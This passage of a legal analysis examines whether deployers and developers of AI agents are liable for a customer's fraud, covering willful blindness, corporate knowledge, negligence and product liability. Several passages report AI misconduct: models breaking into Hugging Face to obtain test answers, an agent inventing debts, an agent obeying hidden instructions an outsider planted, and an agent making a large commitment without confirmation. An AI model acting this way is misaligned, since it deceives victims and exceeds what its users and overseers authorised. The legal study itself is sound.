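One argument for treating deployers more strictly than platforms is that their agents can help wrongdoers more directly. Twitter displayed what ISIS had written, while the agent in the condolence-letter case selected the widows, wrote to them and gave the company a respectable website, all for one customer. A human assistant who did that would have helped the fraud directly, and under *Taamneh* a court can infer culpable participation more easily from direct help. Deployers can also stop misuse more easily than the internet provider in *Cox* could, because suspending an agent usually affects only the customer who misused it, while cutting off an internet connection can punish a whole household or hospital for one person's downloads.

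Deployers can reply that personalized service is not special treatment. Twitter's algorithms also gave every user a different feed, and the Supreme Court still regarded ISIS as an ordinary user because the same system served everyone. The agent would likewise have written the same letters for an honest firm. *Taamneh* lets greater assistance make up for less knowledge, but that does not help the victims if the deployer knew nothing, and even Hamilton knew that something illegal was going on. If specific help were enough alone, a deployer would abet every fraud that its customers prepared with the agent, and it could protect itself only by refusing much honest work, including letters to the bereaved.

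The deployers' reply is convincing while no human at the company knows about the fraud, but much weaker once someone does. Twitter did not know about the planned attack, the gun makers did not know which dealers were corrupt, and Cox did not know who was using the connection. An employee who has confirmed the condolence-letter fraud knows the customer, the method and the names of the people about to lose $30,000. None of the decisions in those three cases involved a company that knew this much, so a state court could hold the deployer liable without contradicting them. The specific nature of the agent's help would then count heavily against the company.

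In variant A the lie never appears in the requests, so the employee would probably need a victim's complaint as well as the requests to get that information.

### The Florida inquiry into OpenAI

Florida is testing whether aiding and abetting law can apply to a developer that also runs its own service. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced an investigation into OpenAI's role in the Florida State University shooting. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The investigation relies on a state law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal.

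ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors need to show that someone at OpenAI had the knowledge and intent. Their subpoena is consistent with a search for that person. It requests the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

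The inquiry was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). It is separate from the civil case that Uthmeier filed on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In the civil case, the state has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

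OpenAI's response to a private lawsuit over the shooting suggests how it would defend a criminal charge. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the evidence supports that, a charge of aiding and abetting should fail, however useful the chatbot's answers were. Uthmeier is meanwhile seeking a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

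### Laws that require less than purpose

In New York, a helper who does not care whether the crime succeeds can already be guilty of criminal facilitation. A person commits this offence by giving someone the means or opportunity to commit a crime, "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one, if the help in fact aids a felony. Facilitating a fraud is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, but facilitating one of the gravest felonies, such as murder, is itself a felony.

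English law has long been stricter with indifferent suppliers. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a Coal Board weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court held the Board guilty of aiding the offence. Mr Justice Devlin remarked that a person who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to answer almost the same question in *Rosemond*.

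The Serious Crime Act 2007 added three offences for acts capable of encouraging or assisting crime. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist. Section 45 requires only a belief that the offence will happen and that the act will help. Section 46 covers a helper who believes that at least one of several offences will happen but does not know which.

In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of Omar Sadique, whose business supplied chemicals that were legal to sell but that drug dealers used to dilute their product. A company that ran agents mainly for people it believed to be fraudsters could face similar liability, even if it never learned what any particular customer was planning.

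| Law | What the helper must intend or believe | Must someone commit the main crime? |
|---|---|---|
| US, § 2(a) | Intends to facilitate the crime | Yes |
| New York, facilitation | Believes that they are probably helping someone who intends a crime | Yes, a felony |
| England, section 44 | Intends to encourage or assist the crime | No |
| England, section 45 | Believes that the crime will happen and that the act will help | No |
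| England, section 46 | Believes that one or more of several crimes will happen and that the act will help | No |

The difference between "probable" and "will happen" could decide a case. Suppose an employee of the deployer reads the day-18 alert, thinks there is a 60 percent chance of fraud and leaves the agent running. That belief is strong enough for New York's offence but not for section 45. The 2007 Act also gives people who acted reasonably a defence to charges under sections 45 and 46, which might protect a company that keeps an account open for two days at the request of the police.

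Lower standards like these would fill much of the gap left by § 2(a), but they also give companies a reason to close accounts on moderate suspicion. New York limits this effect by keeping the penalty small and requiring that a felony actually be committed. A legislature that combined New York's standard of belief with England's penalties, which go up to ten years for fraud, would put much more pressure on deployers to drop honest customers who look suspicious.

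### The deployer before and after day 18

In the condolence-letter case, nobody acts on the alert, and the deployer's position depends on what its staff knew at that point. The table assumes that variant A applies and that the agent does more work afterwards.

| What happens at the deployer | Federal aiding and abetting | New York facilitation | England, section 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 17: nobody suspects fraud | No | No | No |
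| Day 18: nobody reads the alert | No | No | No |
| An employee thinks fraud probable and does nothing | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| An employee is sure of the fraud and does nothing | Arguable | Likely | Likely |
| An employee is sure and helps the user avoid the monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row would change if staff had left the alert unread to avoid finding out, because willful blindness can count as knowledge. The fourth row is the most uncertain. A prosecutor would quote Kagan's statement that a participant who knows the scheme intends it, and the company would answer that selling a subscription is not participation. The California court's remarks in *Lauria* about suppliers who know of very serious crimes would somewhat help the prosecutor.

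This argument depends on the agent's later work. If the agent writes another batch of letters after day 18, the deployer has given new help. If the user sends no more requests, the deployer has only failed to intervene, and an omission seldom counts as aiding unless the deployer had a duty to act.

This also limits how much the victims could recover from the deployer as an abettor. It would not owe the first $300,000, which ten people paid before the alert. If twelve of the thirty later victims had already received their letters by day 18, and the agent wrote to the other eighteen afterwards, the deployer's new help would connect most clearly to the losses of those eighteen, which make up $540,000 of the remaining $900,000. The twelve would have to show that some later task, such as keeping the website running, substantially assisted the fraud against them.

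The developer is unlikely to be an abettor before or after day 18, because it never sees the alert. Even if the deployer forwarded the alert, the developer might be unable to stop one user without cutting off the deployer and all its honest customers. Sotomayor thought Cox was in much the same position when it sold connections to smaller internet companies. If a developer runs its own agents, the deployer's analysis applies to it instead.

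In variant B, § 2(a) is hard to apply because the user believes the script, so nobody has committed a fraud that the deployer could have aided. But suppose an employee read the script, realised that the AI agent had invented the debts and deliberately let it keep supplying the script. The user would then be the employee's innocent agent, and a prosecutor could try to charge the employee under § 2(b) with causing the fraud.

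## Willful blindness, recklessness and knowledge scattered through a company

A deployer faces a much lower risk of criminal liability if nobody there knows about a customer's fraud, which gives it a reason not to find out. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this strategy by treating people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Companies raise a further problem, because several employees may each know part of a fact that none of them knows in full.

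### The copied deep fryer

The leading decision is a civil case about patents. Sunbeam, an American company, wanted deep fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by SEB, a French company, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that its design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring opinion.

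In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reproduces in full, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a jury could find Pentalpha willfully blind. The test has two requirements:

1. **Belief.** The defendant personally believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. **Avoidance.** The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

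Recklessness, by contrast, requires awareness only of a substantial risk, and negligence requires no awareness at all. The lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and a person can be indifferent without making any effort to avoid learning the truth. An employee of the deployer who sees a one-in-five chance of fraud and does nothing is reckless at most, while one who thinks fraud almost certain and tells colleagues to stop forwarding the widows' complaints is willfully blind.

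The willful blindness doctrine came from nineteenth-century English law. Its best-known American application is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), about a man who drove across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. He admitted noticing the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The court upheld his conviction for knowingly possessing the drug, relying partly on the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge as awareness of a high probability. Simons (2022) points out in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that the Code does not require avoidance, so equating its test with willful blindness is misleading. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction based on *Jewell*, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth. Under the instruction, jurors may not convict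 someone who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Jewell* as an appeal judge and again in *Global-Tech* as a Supreme Court justice. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, giving the example of a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying.

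Simons accepts the doctrine in principle, because a reckless person with a bad reason for staying ignorant can be as culpable as one who knows. But he thinks courts should narrow it sharply or suspend it until research shows juries can apply it fairly. Courts seldom say, for example, how high a "high probability" must be. Simons believes the Code's drafters meant more than 50 percent.

### Logs, retention, alerts and monitors

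The belief requirement protects deployers more than it first appears to. Suppose 200 of a deployer's 100,000 customers are fraudsters. The company can be practically certain that its agents are helping with fraud somewhere, but any particular customer has only a one in 500 chance of being a fraudster. Pentalpha, by contrast, had one fryer and strong reason to think that someone had patented it. Even if a prosecutor showed that the deployer blinded itself to the fact that some customers commit fraud, that would prove only general knowledge, which was not enough to make the gun manufacturers liable in *Smith & Wesson*.

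The table applies the test to four choices that a deployer might make.

| Choice | Belief | Avoidance | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off logs | Only if staff already suspect a particular customer | Yes, if the aim is not to find out | Customers' privacy |
| Shortening retention to keep records out of court | Same | Doubtful, since deletion mainly hides records from outsiders | Data protection law |
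| Leaving alerts unread | Only if staff have other grounds for suspicion or know that such alerts are usually right | Disputed, unless someone orders staff not to look | Too many false alarms |
| Declining to build a monitor | Usually not | Usually not | Privacy, cost |

If a manager reads two widows' complaints, concludes that a customer is probably a fraud and switches off logging for that customer's account alone, both requirements for willful blindness are met. Neither would be met if the deployer had stopped logging for everyone a year earlier because its customers included law firms and therapists. Mixed motives are harder to judge. According to Simons, the First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to escape criminal liability, while the Ninth does not. He would at least require a culpable choice, which would protect a deployer that had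 a sincere privacy reason.

A deployer that deletes its logs after 30 days can still read them on day 18. A company that shortens retention to defeat a lawsuit is hiding evidence from other people, and if it expects a federal investigation, the more natural charge is obstruction. Destroying records to impede such an investigation carries up to twenty years in prison. But very short retention can blind the company too, because if each request is deleted after a day, nobody can read the sixty requests together. Short retention also has a strong innocent explanation, since EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

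**Alerts.** Pentalpha actively kept its lawyer uninformed, whereas an employee who never opens an alert has done nothing. *Global-Tech* appears to require active efforts, but the Seventh Circuit has accepted purely psychological avoidance, which an earlier opinion described as cutting off one's normal curiosity "by an effort of will". Simons finds this troubling because simply deciding not to ask questions would be enough. The earlier opinion conceded that such avoidance is hard to distinguish from a lack of curiosity. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), the same court was more sceptical, although it allowed that failing to ask can amount to evasion when it means avoiding a responsibility. That would make an analyst whose job is to read alerts easier to convict than a salesperson who ignores one. If most alerts are wrong, however, an unopened alert gives no one reason to think fraud is highly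 probable.

A deployer that never builds a monitor usually has no particular customer in mind, so it meets neither requirement for willful blindness. That would change if a trial monitor had flagged the condolence-letter account on strong evidence and managers had cancelled the trial to avoid learning more. Otherwise, the doctrine does not penalise a company for never looking, which gives it an incentive not to investigate.

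### How a company comes to know something

A company's knowledge normally comes from its employees. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), prosecutors had charged a railway and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The company argued that it could not be guilty of an employee's crime. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and borrowed the rule of imputation from tort law, where a company can be liable for acts within an employee's job even if it expressly forbade them. In criminal cases, the employee must also intend to benefit the company, at least in part.

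If one of the deployer's analysts confirms the condolence-letter fraud and leaves the account open to keep the company's subscription income, the analyst's knowledge counts as the company's. But if the user bribed the analyst to keep quiet, the company can argue that the analyst acted only for personal gain.

Under English law, a company is usually guilty only if someone more senior than an ordinary analyst commits the offence. For economic crimes such as fraud, it is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the scope of their authority.

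### Adding up what employees know

Suppose on day 18 a support worker at the deployer reads an email from a widow whose bank has told her there is no debt. An analyst notices that the same account has compiled a list of widowed homeowners. A billing clerk remembers closing the owner's previous account over a fraud complaint. Anyone who had all three facts would suspect fraud, but each fact has an innocent explanation and the three employees never speak to one another.

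The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) is the main authority for adding such fragments of knowledge together. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the same branch and handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total, always more than $10,000, in a single bundle of cash. The bank still had to report each withdrawal, because the regulations counted the cash that changed hands, not the number of cheques. It filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

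The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let a jury convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The First Circuit answered that the instruction was both proper and necessary, because large companies divide knowledge by design.

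*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, traces the doctrine to cases about trucking companies and finds that most courts that have considered it accept it but use it sparingly. Critics object that it can create a guilty mind that no individual had. In the example above, the support worker, the analyst and the clerk are all innocent, and it is not obvious that combining their states of mind produces a guilty one.

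Courts have largely agreed with the critics about intent. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, review the decisions:

- In *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a federal court accepted that a company can have its employees' collective knowledge, but not a culpable state of mind that no single employee had.
- In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, an appeal court refused to let a claimant piece together "scraps" of innocent knowledge.
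- In the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, the judge let an indictment based on the conduct of all the employees stand in 2015. But the final instructions in 2016 required the jury to find that a particular employee had acted willfully.

Nyquist and colleagues think that even the *Bank of New England* conviction rested on one person, the head teller Patricia Murphy. A teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". This reading is plausible but incomplete. The jury had acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence, and the First Circuit also upheld the bank's conviction on the ground that staff had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker avoiding the reports, and their failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could amount to "flagrant indifference" by the bank as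 an organisation.

Federal law required the bank to file a report, and the pooled knowledge concerned that duty. No comparable law requires the deployer in the condolence-letter case to report a suspicious customer, so a prosecutor would be using pooled knowledge to prove that the deployer took part in someone else's fraud. That is much closer to the pooling of intent that courts have rejected.

The best argument for the doctrine is that, without it, a company could protect itself by keeping its employees from sharing information. But courts can address deliberate separation without the doctrine. If managers at the deployer barred support staff from sharing complaints with analysts so that nobody could put the facts together, the managers might themselves be willfully blind. The Justice Department has also become less interested in relying on pooled knowledge. According to Nyquist and colleagues,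 senior officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. Another administration could change that policy, possibly before the time limit for prosecuting today's conduct runs out.

English criminal law has been even less willing to combine employees' faults. After seven people died in the Southall rail crash of 1997, the Court of Appeal held that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identifiable individual was also guilty. Parliament responded with a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which applies only to deaths and depends on how senior management organised the company's activities.

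### Whether a machine's record is the company's knowledge

In variant B, the false claim about the debt is in the deployer's logs from the moment the agent writes it. A monitor may also have recorded a high fraud score on day 18. If these records counted as knowledge, the deployer would have known about the false claim even though no human there had read it.

Under the ordinary rule, information held only by AI agents does not count as the company's knowledge, because imputation transfers a human being's knowledge to a company and software has none to transfer. Just Security expects companies to face more liability for their agents' acts as they delegate more work to them, and suggests that courts applying *New York Central* would ask whether an agent acted within the scope of its "employment". That analogy works better for acts than for mental states, because the traffic manager in that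 case was a human being whose guilty mind the law could attribute to the railway.

The Singapore civil case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) gives some support to the ordinary rule. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one company's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether that company knew the buyers were making a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, not at anything the program had recorded. But the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A court might be less willing to look only at the programmer's mind when an AI agent chooses its own steps.

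Under the ordinary rule, a deployer would know what human reviewers noticed in its traffic, but it could avoid that knowledge by replacing them with software. Treating every log entry as knowledge would be worse, because the deployer would then "know" of every crime that left even an obscure trace in its records, and the companies with the most complete logs would face the most liability. It makes more sense to treat a machine's record as evidence of what people at the company knew or should have known.

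Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, develop this approach. They reject legal personhood for AI and propose that courts examine how a system was designed and how it behaves as evidence of human fault. Three features stand in for the usual elements:

1. **Goal-directedness, for intent.** A system designed to get around copyright protection would suggest that its makers intended infringement. An instruction to maximise engagement at all costs might suggest recklessness or negligence.
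2. **Predictive processing, for foresight.** If a system's own risk scores or warnings identified a danger, its developer could not credibly call the danger unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to a drug company whose clinical data predicted a side effect.
3. **Safety architecture, for care.** Safeguards that users can easily bypass would suggest carelessness if better ones were feasible, while thorough testing would help the defence.

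They would also draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, to help a court divide the blame.

The proposal is most useful for proving negligence. A score of 0.95 beside the condolence-letter account would be good evidence that a careful deployer should have investigated. Mukherjee and Chang call this *constructive* knowledge, meaning what a person ought to have known. But most serious crimes require actual knowledge or willful blindness, which the score would help to prove only if someone saw it or deliberately avoided seeing it.

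Inferring intent from the agent's goals is riskier. Mukherjee and Chang rely on *Bank of New England*, but the passage they cite is about pooling knowledge, and later courts have refused to pool intent in the same way. An agent can also pursue a goal by means that nobody wanted. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, but this does not show that OpenAI's staff wanted a break-in. What the staff wrote in the models' instructions, and what they did after learning of earlier misbehaviour, would be much better evidence of their intent.

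### Offences that require only recklessness

Recklessness would be easier for prosecutors to prove than willful blindness, because it requires neither a high probability nor any effort to stay ignorant. But it is difficult to find an offence to charge, because crimes of recklessness mostly concern death and injury. The Model Penal Code makes it a minor offence to recklessly cause someone financial loss by deception. That might cover a user in variant B who suspected the script was false, but it is a weak response to a loss of $1.2 million.

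Recklessness would matter more if an agent's work put lives at risk, for example by arranging unsafe medical treatment. Three American cases show how much awareness of the danger prosecutors have had to prove.

In 1978, three teenagers died in Indiana when the fuel tank of their Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew about a dangerous design flaw and chose to save money rather than fix it. The jury acquitted the company. The case showed that a state could prosecute a manufacturer for a reckless design, but that a conviction would be difficult to win.

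In *People v. Knoller* (2007), Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control in about thirty earlier incidents. Several people had warned Knoller or advised her to muzzle the dogs, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She still took them through the building unmuzzled. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder required her to be aware that she was endangering someone's life. She did not have to know that death was highly probable, as the trial judge had required, but knowing that somebody might be seriously hurt was not enough.

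In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The following March, a county attorney decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors instead charged the backup driver, who was streaming a television programme when the car crashed and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how blame can fall on the nearest human. Federal investigators published their final report months after the decision not to charge Uber. They named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

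Knoller received specific warnings about particular animals, saw the danger repeatedly and could have prevented the death with a muzzle. Ford's engineers and Uber's managers dealt with risks spread across many cars and journeys, in products that were mostly used safely. By that comparison, a developer that knows its model sometimes gives dangerous advice is more like Ford, while a deployer is more like Knoller if it leaves one account's agent running after thirty reports that the agent is sending people unsafe treatment plans. Just Security similarly suggests that liability would require repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm, and a decision not to use feasible safeguards.

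### The day-18 alert under each standard

The deployer in the condolence-letter case received only one alert, and its legal position depends on who saw the alert and what they did. The table assumes variant A. Recklessness here refers only to the state of mind, since there may be no suitable offence to charge.

| What happens at the deployer | Knowledge | Willful blindness | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
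| The alert waits in a queue and nobody opens it | No | No | Unlikely |
| An analyst reads it, sees a 30 percent chance of fraud and closes it | No | No | Likely |
| Three employees each hold one innocent fragment | Only by adding the fragments together | No, unless managers kept them apart on purpose | Unlikely |
| An analyst thinks fraud highly probable and has the widows' complaints deleted unread | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
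| An analyst confirms the fraud with a victim and leaves the account open | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

In the second row, the analyst has noticed a real risk and ignored it without good reason, but 30 percent is not a high probability on Simons's reading. If the analyst had put the chance at 90 percent and closed the alert, the dispute would mostly be about avoidance. A prosecutor would argue that the analyst closed the alert to avoid finding out, and the defence would call it inaction.

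The facts in the fourth row would let a prosecutor prove knowledge, but not a wish for the fraud to succeed. A federal aiding and abetting charge would therefore be no more certain than one against an employee who is sure of the fraud and does nothing. The prosecutor would not need willful blindness for New York's facilitation offence, because believing the crime probable is enough.

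## Civil claims when no guilty mind can be proved

If nobody at the deployer opened the day-18 alert, a prosecutor has little to charge the company with, and in variant B there may be no crime at all. The forty victims can still sue, because many civil claims do not require a guilty mind. Civil aiding and abetting requires some knowledge of the wrongdoing, so if the company knew nothing, the victims would need a claim based on carelessness, a defective product, or a rule that imposes liability regardless of fault.

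### Getting the money back from the user

In variant B, the victims' simplest claim is against the user. Under American and English law, a person who receives money paid by mistake generally has to return it, even if they did nothing wrong. The victims paid to settle debts that did not exist. A recipient who has spent the money in good faith can sometimes reduce the claim, but this user's false statement caused the mistake, which weakens that defence.

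In English law, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 also offers damages against a person whose false statement persuades someone to make a contract with them, unless that person proves they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A user who had seen only an AI agent's script, and none of the loan documents, would struggle to prove that.

These claims are worth little if the user has lost or hidden the $1.2 million. In variant C, the account holder never received any of it, and the victims may be unable to find the outsider. Victims in Britain could often seek compensation from the banks. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked by a fraudster into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. American banks have no such general duty, so American victims would seek compensation from the deployer and the developer.

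### Negligence towards strangers

Besides carelessness and causation, a claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the law compensates their kind of loss. A company can owe that duty to strangers, but in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court limited it to people a careful person would have foreseen to be at risk. The recipients of the condolence letters are easy to foresee as a group because the agent selected each of them by name.

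The closest precedent may be *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). Liam Youens paid an internet information broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker must take reasonable care when it sells a client someone else's personal information, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks. An agent that compiles a list of recently widowed homeowners does similar work, although it takes the names from public notices.

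Unlike Boyer, the widows lost only money, and courts seldom award damages for negligence that causes purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents away. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), the victim of an investment fraud sued the bank where the fraudster had an account. A federal appeals court rejected the negligence claim because the bank owed no duty to someone who was not its customer.

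A deployer would rely heavily on both decisions. The victims could argue that a bank never contacts the people its customers defraud, but the agent chose the widows and wrote to them. That argument is reasonable but untested, and in most states the negligence claim would probably fail at this point. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had caused a physical injury, such as by arranging unsafe medical treatment.

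If a court did find a duty, the victims would have to show that the company took too little care. American courts often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose the deployer's agents write 10,000 scripts a year telling people that they owe money, and one of those scripts causes a loss of $1.2 million. Checking each script for evidence of the debt would catch half of such cases, saving an average of $600,000 a year. If each check costs $5, the total is $50,000 a year, and a company that skips the checks is careless. If each check costs $100, the total is $1 million, which is more than the checks save, so a careful company may skip them.

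The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has argued that courts should instead ask whether that general type of failure was foreseeable. Under that test, the invented debts would count as foreseeable, since models are widely known to make things up sometimes. Yao accepts the argument as a basis for a duty of care but thinks it does not help a court divide the blame.

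### When another person's crime cuts off liability

Someone else's later act can be a superseding cause, which relieves even a careless company of liability for the harm that follows. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway tank car derailed and spilled gasoline in Louisville, and a man lit a match that set off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

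Modern courts protect careless defendants less than earlier courts did. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest.

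In variant A, the deployer would have a good argument for the first 17 days. It had no particular reason to expect fraud from a company that seemed to help bereaved people with paperwork, and the user then chose to lie. The argument is much weaker after day 18, because the alert was a warning about that account. If the deployer had a duty to act on the alert, which is a separate question, ignoring it would be careless precisely because of the risk of fraud.

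In variant B, there is no criminal to blame. The user was at most careless in trusting the script, and it is foreseeable that people will trust computer output that sounds confident. In variant C, the outsider committed a deliberate crime by planting hidden instructions, but a deployer that carelessly left its agent open to such instructions could hardly argue that the crime was a superseding cause.

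English courts usually ask at an earlier stage whether the defendant had a duty to guard against another person's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, because it had no reason to expect the fire.

### Defective products

Product liability lets injured people claim from a manufacturer they never dealt with. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

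- **Manufacturing.** The item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- **Design.** The design itself is unsafe. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative was available.
- **Warning.** The maker failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Only the rule for manufacturing defects is truly strict. The usual tests for design and warnings involve much the same questions as negligence.

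It is also uncertain whether an AI agent is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the chatbot app could be a product and that the claims were about its design, not its expressive content. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeal court has reviewed that ruling.

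Victims in variant B would therefore need to base their claim on the agent's design, arguing that it had no step for checking a debt before it told a stranger to pay. If they complained that the script was false, their claim would be about words, like the mushroom pickers' claim. Victims in variant C could also bring a design claim, based on the agent's failure to separate its owner's instructions from text on a web page, although the developer would reply that no available design stops every such attack. In variant A, it is hard to find any defect, because the letters did what letters are supposed to do.

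In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) suggests classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would greatly help claimants, who would not have to prove carelessness or show that a better design was possible. But they would still have to trace the invented debt to the data, and a model can make things up even if its training data was good. Product liability also seldom covers purely financial loss, so the widows would face the same obstacle as in negligence.

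### Treating the agent as an employee

Victims would not have to identify a careless human if the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applied to AI agents. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law suggests that the rule does not apply, because it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent.

Courts can sometimes reach a similar result without the employment rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages.

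In the condolence-letter case, it is unclear who the employer would be. The user set the goals, but the deployer supplied the agent and could suspend it, like a staffing firm that supplies temporary workers. When a worker is on loan, courts usually ask who controlled the task that caused the harm. Here that could well be the user, whom the victims can already sue.

The employee must also have committed a wrong that the employer can be held liable for. Software owes no duties, so a court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable. A human assistant who invented the debts in variant B clearly would be. In variant C, a human assistant who fell for a convincing forged email might not be, and then there would be no wrong for the employer to be held liable for.

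### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao tries to adapt these rules by looking at how the human and the agent were working together when the harm began. The main evidence would be the log of requests, tool calls and approvals. A single incident can pass through several stages, so a court would classify the harmful step itself:

1. **Pure tool use.** The human controls each step and decides what to do with the result, as with a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
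2. **Collaborative planning.** Either the human sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent recommends something and the human does it.
3. **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues an aim that no human gave it or approved.

A court would separate collaboration from drift by looking in the log for a human goal and a chain of subgoals or tool calls leading from it to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the agent's permissions covered that step and whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking. An unauthorised step can still count as collaboration if it was a means to the user's goal.

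In Yao's example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. This was collaboration because the sponsorship was a way to reach his goal. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would fall mainly on whoever let the agent make large commitments without confirmation.

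When a user follows an agent's advice, Yao relies on the rules for professionals who consult experts. Users should question advice that looks wrong, but the developer may be liable if the system hid its uncertainty. For drift, Yao applies the employment rule on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. An employer is not liable for a frolic, so the user would not be liable for drift, but the developer would be strictly liable for a design that allowed it.

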